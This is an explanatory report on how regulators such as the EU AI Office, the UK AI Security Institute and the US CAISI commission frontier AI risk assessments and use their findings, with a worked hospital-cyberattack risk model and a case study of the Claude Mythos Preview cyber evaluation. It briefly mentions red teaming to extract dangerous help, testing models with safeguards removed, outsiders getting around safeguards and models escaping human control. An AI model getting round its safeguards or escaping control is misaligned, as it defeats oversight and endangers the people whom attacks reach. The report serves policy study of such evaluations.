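# How regulators use the frontier AI risk assessments they commission

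## Who commissions risk assessments of frontier AI, and how they work

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind the assistants and software agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Governments want to know how much harm these models could cause and whether to act. Few regulators have the staff or computers to find out alone, so they order risk assessments from contractors, government laboratories or panels of scientists. Only some of the findings change a decision. The commissioning body is the body that orders an assessment and intends to use it, and the assessor is whoever carries it out.

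The most advanced AI models keep changing, so assessors have to choose which ones to test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, described how it chose in its first year in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It picked models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using the amount of computing power spent on training as a rough guide, and acknowledged that this approach could miss other risky systems. EU law defines a category called general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, whose providers must address risks of large-scale harm. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, these risks include cyber-attacks, incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and models that escape human control, manipulate people or endanger their fundamental rights.

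### From a test score to a decision

A model evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. A risk assessment is a reasoned estimate of what harm could occur, how likely it is and how severe it would be, with the uncertainty stated. Risk management is the decision about what to do, based on the risk as well as law, cost and values.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows the international standards in using "risk management" for a whole cycle of planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Regulators often use the term only for the decision about how to respond to a risk, and this narrower sense is more useful when one organisation estimates the risk and another has to act on it. "Evaluation" is also easy to misread, because in the standards it means judging whether a risk is acceptable rather than testing a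 model.

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a regulator wants to know whether a new model would help criminals break into hospital networks. The assessor gives the model 100 "capture the flag" tasks, in which it must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. It solves 60, compared with 35 for the best earlier model. This model evaluation does not by itself show whether the model would help criminals break into hospital networks.

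To get from the score to harm, the assessor needs a risk model: a step-by-step account of how a model could lead to harm, with an estimate for each step where possible. Suppose criminals make *N* = 200 serious attempts on hospitals a year, and a share *s* = 0.5 of those attempts would use the new model. An attempt succeeds with probability *p₀* = 0.02 without the model and *p₁* = 0.05 with it. The number of extra successful attacks a year is then

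*N* × *s* × (*p₁* − *p₀*) = 200 × 0.5 × 0.03 = 3.

At €10 million of damage per attack, that comes to €30 million a year. The least certain number is *p₁*. The test score is relevant evidence, but a capture-the-flag exercise may have no defenders watching the network and no staff to deceive. Given the same score of 60 out of 100, experts might put *p₁* anywhere from 0.03 to 0.10, which gives 1 to 8 extra attacks and €10 million to €80 million of damage a year. The risk assessment consists of that range and the reasoning behind it.

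Suppose the regulator has set a threshold, which is a result fixed in advance at which a stated action is considered or taken. In this case, the provider must strengthen its safeguards above two extra attacks a year. The central estimate of 3 exceeds the threshold, but the low estimate of 1 does not. Safeguards that cut *s* to 0.1 would lower the central estimate to 0.6 and the high estimate to 1.6, both below the threshold. They would also cost money and turn away some of the people who defend hospital networks, and the regulator would need legal authority to order them. More testing can narrow the range of estimates, but the regulator must still decide how cautious to be, and so whether to act on the middle of the range or the top.

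The AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that without rigorous risk modelling, "we cannot translate evaluation results into actual assessments of risks." It had found that models' performance varied greatly across areas of cyber work, so a low score in one area gave little reassurance about the others. Its long-term aim was to link each threshold to a set of tests and define in advance which results would cross it. At the time, it thought the science was too immature for anyone to certify a model as safe.

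### Four ways to arrange the work

A regulator can buy an assessment from a contractor by writing a specification and inviting bids. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, has used this process in a call for tenders on technical assistance for AI safety. One lot covers the safety and security of AI agents, according to the Commission.

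A government institute can assess models with its own staff. The General Services Administration runs a platform where US federal agencies try out AI models. In March 2026 it teamed up with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing body in the Commerce Department, for help evaluating models before agencies put them to use, FedScoop reported in *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*.

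A government can also mandate a panel of experts to write a report, mostly by weighing existing evidence. The White House told the Associated Press that President Trump has commissioned one on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*). Such reports can inform the other arrangements, as when AISI drew on the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI to choose which risks to test for.

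Finally, a company can assess its own model or pay an outside firm to do so. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promote such firms, though the Associated Press noted that the companies can limit the firms' access and do without their evaluations.

Company assessments, however good they are, do not count as commissioned in the sense that matters for regulators. When a contractor, an institute or a panel does the work, a public body has ordered it to inform a decision or a policy. A company chooses its own question, who answers it and, unless the law requires otherwise, how much of the answer outsiders see. The AI Act obliges providers of systemic-risk models to assess their risks, and a regulator may read the results closely, but it did not commission them. If they don't help it decide, the fault may lie with the company or the law, but not with what the regulator ordered.

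DualChem, a 600-question chemistry test, came out of a partnership between CAISI and the private firm Scale AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* gives Scale's results for about 30 frontier models. The models were right about half the time, and the best was right about 67% of the time. They usually answered even after identifying a question as potentially harmful. A government can use DualChem in a risk assessment, but the test does not estimate how many people would try to make a weapon or how many would succeed.

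Some institute work is also commissioned only loosely. AISI has largely chosen which models and risks to study under a standing mandate, rather than answering a specific question from a regulator. This still counts as commissioned work because the state pays for it and sets its purpose, but it can more easily produce findings that no official needs.

### The main bodies and what they can demand

The AI Office is the one with legal enforcement powers. It commissions assessments and can also evaluate models itself. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models by demanding documents, obtaining access to models for evaluation, requiring corrective measures and imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) sets out. It has since sent its first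 requests for information to over 30 providers, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. According to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, it employs more than 125 people, including technology specialists, lawyers and economists, and one of its six units deals with AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

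The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, advises the Commission's policy departments on subjects from nuclear safety to food. Its main link to AI regulation is the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a team it hosts that has a place on the AI Board, where EU member states coordinate on the AI Act. The Joint Research Centre makes no rules and has no enforcement powers of its own over AI companies, so it needs the AI Office's powers or the company's consent to study a closed model in depth.

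AISI belongs to the UK's science and technology ministry. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. It tests models before and after release, focusing on the autonomy of AI agents, effects on society, how well safeguards hold, and misuse in chemistry, biology and cyber-attacks. It gets access before release through cooperation with the companies. AISI does not license models, so its findings take effect only if a minister, a regulator or the company itself acts on them.

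CAISI is the American counterpart, and its position is less stable. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement and standards agency. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed and restructured it (Goldman, *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, 2026). By October 2026 its official name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president's preferred term for AI, though most of its published work carries the name CAISI. Its mandate is to reach voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments (NIST, *Center for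 Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*).

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. One CAISI director had lost the job within days in April. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director became acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that a White House office had asked CAISI officials to report to it informally.

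CAISI still publishes guidance. In October 2026 it, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance for incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed. NIST is also taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a CAISI draft about measuring uplift, the help a model gives people beyond what they could manage without it. But public findings about particular models, the part a regulator elsewhere could have used, seem to have stopped.

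Of these four bodies, only the AI Office can compel a company to give it access to a model. The United States has no single comprehensive federal law on AI, as Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) explains. In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities but did not publish the text, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an open question.

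Cooperation with CAISI may not be entirely voluntary. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that the administration imposed export controls on one leading AI company earlier in 2026, and that a senior official has said it would probably do so again to a company that does not cooperate. A company that refuses CAISI may therefore be penalized even if it has broken no law. That leverage belongs to the administration, and CAISI cannot use it on its own. CAISI does not need a developer's permission to test a model whose weights, the numbers that make it run, have been published. It has assessed the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

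### From the question to the follow-up

An assessment starts with a question, and the wrong question can undermine the rest of the work. Asking "How good is this model at hacking?" produces a ranking, but a regulator deciding on safeguards needs to ask something closer to "How many more attacks would succeed without them, and how certain is that estimate?" This planning stage also settles which harms count, whom to consult and how much risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues add that decision-makers must look beyond a system's intended uses, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse it.

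The next step is a contract or, for a government institute, a mandate or memorandum. It sets the budget, the deadline, the rules for handling confidential information and the right to publish. Terms that are too specific can make the assessment less useful. If the contract names the models and the tests, and a much stronger model comes out six months later, the assessor can meet every term and still deliver an assessment of a model that few people still use.

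The assessor also needs access to a suitable version of the model. The public version refuses many dangerous requests, so testing it measures the refusals as much as the underlying ability. For this reason, developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. An assessor without such a version has to break the safeguards first, and a low score may then show only that the attempt failed. A company with no legal duty to provide access can refuse it or allow too little time for testing. Even generous access has limits. Gary McGraw of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning told Goldman that the institute had identified 23 security risks inside the "black box" of frontier models, where only the vendors can manage them.

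Gathering the evidence usually means combining several kinds of test. The AI Security Institute described four:

- automated question sets, which are quick and cover a lot of ground but do not mirror real use
- agent tasks such as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model gets tools and works through many steps
- expert red teaming, in which specialists spend time trying to get dangerous help out of a model
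- human uplift studies, which compare people using the model with people using ordinary tools such as internet search

The automated round took one to two weeks including the report, while full red teaming and human studies could take several weeks.

Doubts about an assessment often start at this step. A clever user with more time may get more out of a model than the assessor did, and AISI admitted it had a long way to go before it could claim its tests came close to showing the most a model can do. Scores can also come out too high if the assessor tunes the set-up on the same tasks it later uses for the test. Checking only an AI agent's final answer is not enough, because the agent can book the right flight but make a huge mistake on the way, as the researcher Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent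 practices for valid and reproducible tests "are only beginning to emerge". Without settled standards, a company that dislikes a finding can challenge the method, sometimes with good reason.

The assessor then writes a draft for review. The commissioning body checks that it answers the question, the company may look for factual errors and trade secrets, and outside experts may test the reasoning. A draft that gives a single number when the evidence supports only a range can give decision-makers false confidence. Reviewers' comments, on the other hand, can soften a finding until nobody needs to act on it. Critics of CAISI's informal line to the White House fear that officials could alter or mute its findings in deference to the industry, though no such case has been documented so far.

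The simplest delivery failure is a late report. If it arrives after the company has released its model, the regulator can only ask for corrections to a model already in use. A report can also arrive on time but reach too few people. Legislators cannot use findings they have not seen, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why CAISI's reports on particular systems had stopped appearing in public.

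When a regulator decides how to act on an assessment, it must also consider the law, its budget, competing benefits and politics, which the assessment leaves out. It may accept all the findings and still have no power to act. AISI and CAISI are always in this position, since neither can order a company to change a model. The AI Office can require changes, but the estimated range of risk may straddle its threshold, as in the hospital example, and the provider may argue for the low end. In the United States, there is often no threshold. The Cato Institute complains that nothing defines when a company has failed to keep its commitments, and that no one knows which agency is responsible for checking.

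Follow-up means checking whether the company did what the regulator asked and whether the finding still holds. A finding can become outdated quickly. The AI Security Institute listed changes that should prompt a new test: adding a web search tool, giving the model a longer memory for text, letting customers retrain it, or an outsider finding a new way around the safeguards. In the hospital example, any of these could raise *p₁* from 0.05 to 0.10 without the provider releasing a new model. If nobody has the job or the money to test again, the regulator keeps relying on an estimate of 3 extra attacks a year when the true figure has risen to 8.

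## What counts as a regulator using an assessment

Uptake is a regulator's use of an assessment it commissioned. It requires that someone involved in the decision received a finding from the assessment, and that at least one of three things happened as a result: an official came to believe something new, the regulator relied on the finding in an argument, or the decision depended on it. Delivering a report or listing it in a bibliography is not enough.

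Use is better measured by counting findings than by counting reports. If a regulator acts on two of an assessment's ten findings, rejects one with reasons and ignores seven, calling the whole assessment "used" hides the fact that the regulator ignored most of it.

Influence is a narrower idea. A finding influenced a decision if, without it, the decision would have differed in content, timing or strictness. If a regulator quotes a finding to support an order it had already drafted, it has taken up the finding in its stated reasons, but the finding did not influence the order.

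### Kinds of use

In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979), the sociologist Carol Weiss described seven things people may mean when they say that policymakers use research. Later writers usually reduce them to instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use. In the hospital example, use is instrumental if the regulator orders stronger safeguards because of the estimate of three extra attacks. It is conceptual if the assessment changes how officials see the problem, even if they issue no order. For example, officials who had been watching test scores might now also ask how many criminals would adopt the model. Use is symbolic if officials had already agreed on the order in spring, then received the estimate in summer and put it in the press release.

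Weiss thought that research is mostly used conceptually, with ideas entering officials' thinking over years until nobody remembers where they came from. This makes conceptual use the hardest kind to document. Weiss also described a tactical use, in which the content of the research hardly matters. An agency under criticism can reply that it has ordered a study, and put off deciding until the study arrives.

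In *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (2009), which compares immigration policy in the UK, Germany and the European Commission, the political scientist Christina Boswell divided symbolic use into two kinds. In substantiating use, an organisation draws on expertise to support a particular position against rival positions. In legitimising use, it draws on expertise to show that it deserves to be in charge, since having scientists on hand suggests that its decisions will be sound. This can work even if nobody on the policy staff reads the research, so Boswell looked at how organisations behave. An organisation that needs research to set policy connects its researchers to its policy staff and cares about the content, while one that mainly needs authority puts more effort into publicity.

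The same approach works for commissioned assessments, with signs that an outsider has some chance of seeing:

| Kind of use | Signs for it | Signs against it |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental: settles a decision | Officials receive the finding before they decide; the order rests on a number found only in the assessment | An earlier draft already contains the order |
| Conceptual: changes thinking | New scenarios, distinctions or questions in later documents, with the assessor's caveats intact | The same questions and wording as before |
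| Substantiating: backs a position | The headline result appears without its limits; the recommended steps are older than the assessment | Findings that weaken the position appear too |
| Legitimising: raises the body's standing | Publicity about the assessor or the fact of testing; little contact between assessors and the staff who decide | Deciding staff send the assessor follow-up questions |

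One assessment can serve several of these purposes at once, and two departments may use it quite differently.

### Why a citation is weak evidence

A citation does not prove that an assessment influenced a decision, because officials often write down their reasons after they have decided. A lawyer defending an order looks for published support, and a civil servant may cite a sister agency's report out of courtesy. An assessment can also influence a decision without being cited. An official can pick up an idea at a briefing and never see the report, or act on a confidential test that nobody is allowed to name.

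Sequence and detail are better evidence that a regulator used an assessment. Use is more likely if the finding reached the decision-makers before they settled on the action, if a draft changed afterwards, or if the decision contains a number or distinction found only in the assessment. Repeating the assessor's caveats is also a sign of use, because someone who mentions a test's limits has probably read past the summary, although a careful drafter can copy a caveat too. There is nearly always another explanation to rule out, because whatever prompted the assessment may have prompted the decision directly.

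A regulator can also use a finding by rejecting it. If the hospital regulator declines to act on the estimate of three because the tests had no defenders watching the network, and gives its own lower estimate, it has considered the finding and outsiders can check its reply. In one setting, the law requires regulators to explain such a rejection. In 1998 the Council of the EU banned the antibiotic virginiamycin in animal feed, although the scientific committee advising the Commission had seen no immediate risk to public health. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban but held that an institution departing from such an opinion must explain why, with reasoning that at least matches the opinion's scientific level. A regulator that merely "notes" an assessment, or stays silent, falls well short of that standard and should not be counted as having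 used the assessment.

### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

*Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (Cash et al., 2003) gives the best-known account of why some assessments have an effect and others do not. In this account, an assessment is salient if it answers the question the decision-maker faces, credible if its evidence and arguments are scientifically adequate, and legitimate if people see the process behind it as unbiased, respectful of differing values and fair to opposing interests.

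Cash and colleagues argued that it is hard to make an assessment more relevant, credible and fair at the same time. A regulator that helps write the question gets a more relevant answer, but outsiders may then suspect that it steered the result. Involving the affected companies may make the process seem fairer to them but less credible to everyone else. Cash and colleagues recommended steady work at the boundary between experts and decision-makers: communicating in both directions, translating each side's terms and mediating disagreements.

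The evidence for this account comes from comparative case studies on subjects such as El Niño forecasts and groundwater management on the US Great Plains. The studies make the account plausible, but they cannot show how much salience, credibility and legitimacy each contribute. The reasoning may also be circular, because researchers who know that an assessment succeeded will find it easy to describe it as having all three qualities.

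Critics have also questioned the concepts themselves. Ulrich Heink and colleagues (2015), in *Conceptualizing Credibility, Relevance and Legitimacy for Evaluating the Effectiveness of Science–Policy Interfaces*, found the terms ambiguous and hard to measure. Gemma Dunn and Matthew Laing (2017), in *Policy-Makers Perspectives on Credibility, Relevance and Legitimacy*, argued that the framework reflects what scientists think matters. They talked to policymakers and proposed a different list: applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility. Much of that list would fit under salience, so the disagreement is smaller than it appears. The original three concepts are most useful as questions to ask when designing an assessment. Nobody has shown that they predict which findings a regulator will use.

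### What the systematic reviews found

Several systematic reviews have examined how policymakers use evidence. In *Health Policy-Makers' Perceptions of Their Use of Evidence* (2002), Simon Innvær and colleagues reviewed 24 studies containing 2,041 interviews. The factors most often reported to help policymakers use evidence were personal contact with researchers and timely, relevant research, each reported in 13 of the 24 studies.

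Kathryn Oliver and colleagues updated that work in *A Systematic Review of Barriers to and Facilitators of the Use of Evidence by Policymakers* (2014) and found 145 new studies. Most were still about health, though some covered criminal justice, drugs and traffic. The most often reported barriers were poor access to good, relevant research and research that came too late. Collaboration and better relationships with researchers were most often reported to help. Few of the studies defined "policy", "evidence" or "policymaker", and Oliver and colleagues found little data on what happened inside policy processes.

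Most of this research consists of interviews and surveys. Counting the studies that mention lateness shows how often the subject came up, not how many decisions an earlier report would have changed. Respondents also have reasons not to be fully candid. It is more comfortable for an official to say that a report came late than that the minister disliked it, and for a researcher to blame poor access than a weak study.

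In *Truth Tests and Utility Tests* (1980), Weiss and Michael Bucuvalas looked more closely at how officials judge particular work, having 155 decision-makers in mental health rate 50 real research reports. The officials valued sound research and findings that fitted what they already believed, but they also saw use in reports that challenged current policy, which is encouraging for assessors with unwelcome results. Still, they were rating how useful a report would be, and could rate one highly without having to act on it.

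Later studies examined how to increase the use of research. *The Science of Using Science* (2016), by Laurenz Langer and colleagues, covered 36 existing reviews and found that making research easier to access helped when the same programme also gave decision-makers the motivation and opportunity to use it. *What Works to Promote Research-Policy Engagement?* (2022), by Oliver and other colleagues, mapped more than 1,900 initiatives to connect researchers and policymakers and found evaluations of only a small fraction.

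The reviews give a regulator of frontier AI decent reason to have assessments delivered on time and to keep assessors in contact with officials. They give much less reason to believe anyone's account, including the regulator's, of how much a particular report changed a decision.

### The Joint Research Centre's six studies

Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Joint Research Centre ran a pool of outside experts who worked on how to tell which AI models are general-purpose and which pose systemic risk. It released six of the resulting studies on 14 October 2025. Its announcement said the work, done in close collaboration with the AI Office, had "informed" the guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, but did not name any rule that came from a study.

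Those guidelines, on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models, explain which companies the AI Act's rules cover. They lean heavily on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Setting the subjects of the six studies beside the guidelines shows which criteria the Commission chose:

| Subject of the study | What the July 2025 guidelines do | Outcome |
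|---|---|---|
| Training compute thresholds | Use compute as the main test, with 10²³ operations as the guide figure for a general-purpose model | Same criterion |
| Categorising general-purpose models | Combine compute with the kind of output; exclude large models that can do only a narrow task | Generality judged mostly through a stand-in |
| Treating a modified model as new because its behaviour has changed | Count whoever modifies a model as a provider if the change takes over a third of the original compute | Behaviour left out as the trigger |
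| Identifying high-impact capabilities | Keep the Act's presumption at 10²⁵ operations; let providers argue against it with evidence such as benchmark results | Capability in a supporting role |
| Safety benchmarks for systemic risk | Set no benchmark, since they deal with who is covered | Outside their scope |
| A model's reach | Add no figure to the Act's own, 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Nothing new |

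Compute is the clearest match, but it is poor evidence of influence. The figure of 10²⁵ was already in the Act when it entered into force in August 2024, a month before the experts started. The figure for general-purpose models changed after they started. The Commission's consultation draft of April 2025 put it at 10²², and the final text raised it to 10²³. The experts may have argued for the increase, but so may the companies that answered the consultation, many of which stood to escape the rules. The public record does not show which group influenced the change.

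Officials at the Commission may have read the study and liked the idea of using behaviour as the trigger for modified models, but judged it impractical for now. A behavioural test requires someone to run the old and new versions through the same tasks and agree on how much change is enough, whereas a company can count its compute in advance. The Commission described compute as an imperfect proxy and left room to change its approach, which fits this reading. But critics had been saying the same about compute for years, so the Commission may not have taken that view from the study.

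Conceptual use is likely, but the evidence for it comes mostly from the body that supplied the work, and no document links a particular rule to a particular study. The finished studies came out in October, three months after the guidelines, so companies answering the spring consultation could not compare the draft rules with them. The Commission could have resolved most of this uncertainty by publishing a short table of the proposals it accepted or declined, with its reasons.

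### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK has a better-documented case. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited access to selected organisations for defensive security work. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how the AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluated the model.

AISI tested separate hacking skills with capture-the-flag tasks. On expert-level tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, averaged over five runs with up to 50 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). AISI also used cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attacker must chain many steps together. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first scouting a company's network to taking it over, and AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was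 the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It could not finish Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems. Because it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, AISI drew no firm conclusion about its skill with industrial equipment.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it was inside. AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones, because the test systems had no active defenders, lacked the usual defensive tools, and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network. The tests may also have understated the model's ability, since its performance was still improving at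 the limit of 100 million tokens.

Large banks defend their networks, and AISI could not test that case, which is the one a bank supervisor most needs to know about. In Cash's terms, the test was credible but only partly salient for finance. That is hardly a fault, because the science ministry, AISI's parent, commissioned the test, and the financial authorities did not. The Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms behave, were other possible users of it.

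All three were reportedly in urgent talks with banks and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, before AISI published. On 12 April, Reuters' *UK financial regulators rush to assess risks of Anthropic’s latest AI model* (2026) relayed this from a Financial Times story, which Reuters could not verify. By then the US Treasury secretary had met major Wall Street banks about the model, and Anthropic had announced that it had found "thousands" of major vulnerabilities. That could have worried a central bank even without AISI's assessment.

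Officials may still have heard AISI's results privately, because Anthropic had given the institute early access. Before an industry meeting led by the Bank, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the headline result and said, "We've taken action based on our findings." City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat as Bank of England* does not identify the action.

The ministry itself used the assessment when its secretary of state and the security minister wrote to business leaders on 15 April. Their letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), reported that AISI had found Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before, but did not mention that the tests lacked defenders. The ministers then asked companies to take steps they described as the same ones recommended for traditional threats, such as board-level attention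 and the government's Cyber Essentials certificate. This is substantiating use, because they supported old advice with a new finding. The letter also contains some legitimising use, in a passage praising AISI as the most advanced capability of its kind in any government.

Kendall and Jarvis also wrote that capabilities were doubling every 4 months, compared with every 8 previously. The AI Security Institute (AISI) itself was more cautious in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. In February it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, and it could not tell whether Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 marked a faster trend or a one-off jump. Only six of its tasks took eight hours or more, so it had little data on long tasks.

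Ofcom, the communications regulator, cited AISI's evaluation when it wrote to operators of essential services on 21 April. In the letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026), Ofcom told operators to assess the risks and act on them in line with their existing security duties. It linked to the evaluation, so anyone can trace the finding to its source. Ofcom called the model "incrementally" more capable at exploiting vulnerabilities, where the ministers had written "substantially", and AISI's caveats were missing here too. Even so, Ofcom gave the finding as one of its reasons for asking companies to act, and it promised to check on their progress.

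Regulators' use of an assessment is much harder to trace in finance. On 22 April a resilience group convened by the Bank said the sector was "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). But on 12 May Business Today's *UK regulator flags risks from powerful AI models disruptioning finance sector* (2026) quoted Sam Woods, head of the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank's supervisory arm, as expecting "quite significant disruption". On 15 May the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement telling firms to improve board oversight, fix vulnerabilities faster, manage suppliers, strengthen their defences and prepare to recover.

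*The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models* (2026) does not name AISI in either the Bank of England's version or the FCA's. A copy of the FCA text on Neopay's website marks "The cyber capabilities" as an external link, possibly to AISI, but does not show where it leads. The statement's further reading includes an NCSC article on why defenders need to be ready for frontier AI, which may be the joint post that AISI mentions having written with the NCSC. But AISI described that post as already out when it published the Mythos results, so its inclusion would not show that those results had any effect.

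The authorities wrote that current models' cyber capabilities were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve" and left out the caveats, including the one about undefended networks. The AI Security Institute's evaluation does not support a claim that broad. The model failed in 7 of 10 attempts on a cyber range that the institute expected a person to finish in 20 hours. A newer version did better, finishing The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, but the institute repeated that its evidence did not show how these abilities would carry over to defended systems.

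In a footnote, the authorities said they intended only to bring together and reinforce existing messages, not to introduce new expectations. If so, AISI's test can at most have affected the statement's timing, tone or emphasis. The NCSC and Anthropic, among others, could also have influenced those. CMS's *AI and cyber risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to brief members of the international Financial Stability Board at the request of the Bank's governor. The public evidence is too weak to credit AISI with influencing the joint statement. A draft that changed after a briefing from AISI would be good evidence of influence, but a link to AISI's work would show only that the authorities cited it.

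The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) reproduces AISI's chart of task lengths, describes the range results and states that the tests had no active defenders. Because success on undefended networks does not prove that a model can reliably attack a well-defended bank, the Bank also considered other risks, including patching. If AI finds far more flaws, firms and suppliers have to rush out far more fixes, which can cause outages across connected systems even if no attack succeeds. The Bank then set out three scenarios that depended on how fast models improve, how soon criminals get them and how quickly firms adapt. This is unusually well-documented conceptual use, though AISI was one source among several. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) covers the same factors, but its account of the frontier AI discussion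 does not name AISI.

The governor, Andrew Bailey, also kept the caveat in a letter to the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee on 9 July. Bailey (2026) cited AISI's test of GPT-5.5, noted that AISI had taken part in the resilience group's May meeting, and said the Bank was fortunate to have AISI's expertise to draw on. He dated the Bank's focus on the subject to the release of Mythos, not to AISI's evaluation of it. He added that some of the information behind the Bank's view was confidential to individual firms, so the public record may never be complete.

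The regulators returned to the subject on 19 November with "effective practices" on AI, urging firms to replace periodic patching with continuous monitoring of their weak points. They published the practices alongside a consultation on cyber resilience that runs until 26 February 2027, but the practices are non-binding and not part of it, Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) reported. "Our response shouldn't always be more rules," said Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive.

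## Setting the question before the work begins

AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview left out the defended networks that matter most to bank supervisors. A commissioning body can avoid such a mismatch by settling the question with the assessor before the work begins. Environmental regulators call this step problem formulation, and in it the two sides agree on the decision at stake, the options, the harms to cover, how much uncertainty is acceptable and when officials need the answer.

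The National Academies' *The Design of Risk Assessments* explains that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) plans an assessment in two steps. First, officials and affected groups decide why they want the assessment and what it will leave out. Officials and assessors then turn those decisions into a technical plan, with a diagram of the routes from source to harm and a method for studying each one. In one EPA example, a plan to study how a refinery's emissions affect long-term health covers everyone living within 50 km and excludes every route except inhalation. Recording that exclusion should keep readers from assuming that the assessment found food and water to be safe.

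Planning can also save work. In one case, EPA reviewed the diagram before running its models and found that more than a third of the possible analyses were unnecessary.

### A vague commission and one tied to a decision

Take the hospital regulator again, with 200 serious attempts a year, half of them using the new model, and a limit of two extra successful attacks. The success rate is 0.02 without the model and *p₁*, somewhere from 0.03 to 0.10, with it. The regulator could order either of these assessments:

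| What to settle | "How risky is this model?" | A commission tied to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Unstated | Whether to ask the provider for safeguards before release |
| Options | None listed | Do nothing; identity checks on users; release to vetted security firms only |
| Harms | Whatever the assessor thinks important | Extra successful attacks on hospitals per year |
| Acceptable uncertainty | As little as possible | The regulator asks for safeguards if the chance of more than two extra attacks is above one in three |
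| Date | When the report is ready | Three weeks before the planned release |

Extra attacks exceed two when 200 × 0.5 × (*p₁* − 0.02) > 2, or *p₁* > 0.04. So the assessor has to estimate how likely it is that *p₁* is above 0.04. Work that separates 0.03 from 0.05 is worth paying for because it could change whether the regulator asks for safeguards. Separating 0.06 from 0.10 would not change that, though it might change which safeguards the regulator asks for.

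Identity checks would lower *s*, the share of attempts that use the model. Even if *p₁* is 0.10, extra attacks stay within the limit as long as 200 × *s* × 0.08 ≤ 2, so *s* has to fall from 0.5 to 0.125 or less. The regulator therefore needs evidence on whether identity checks can lower *s* that far, and whether criminals who fail them would switch to an equally good model. An assessor asked only how risky the model is would have little reason to study either question.

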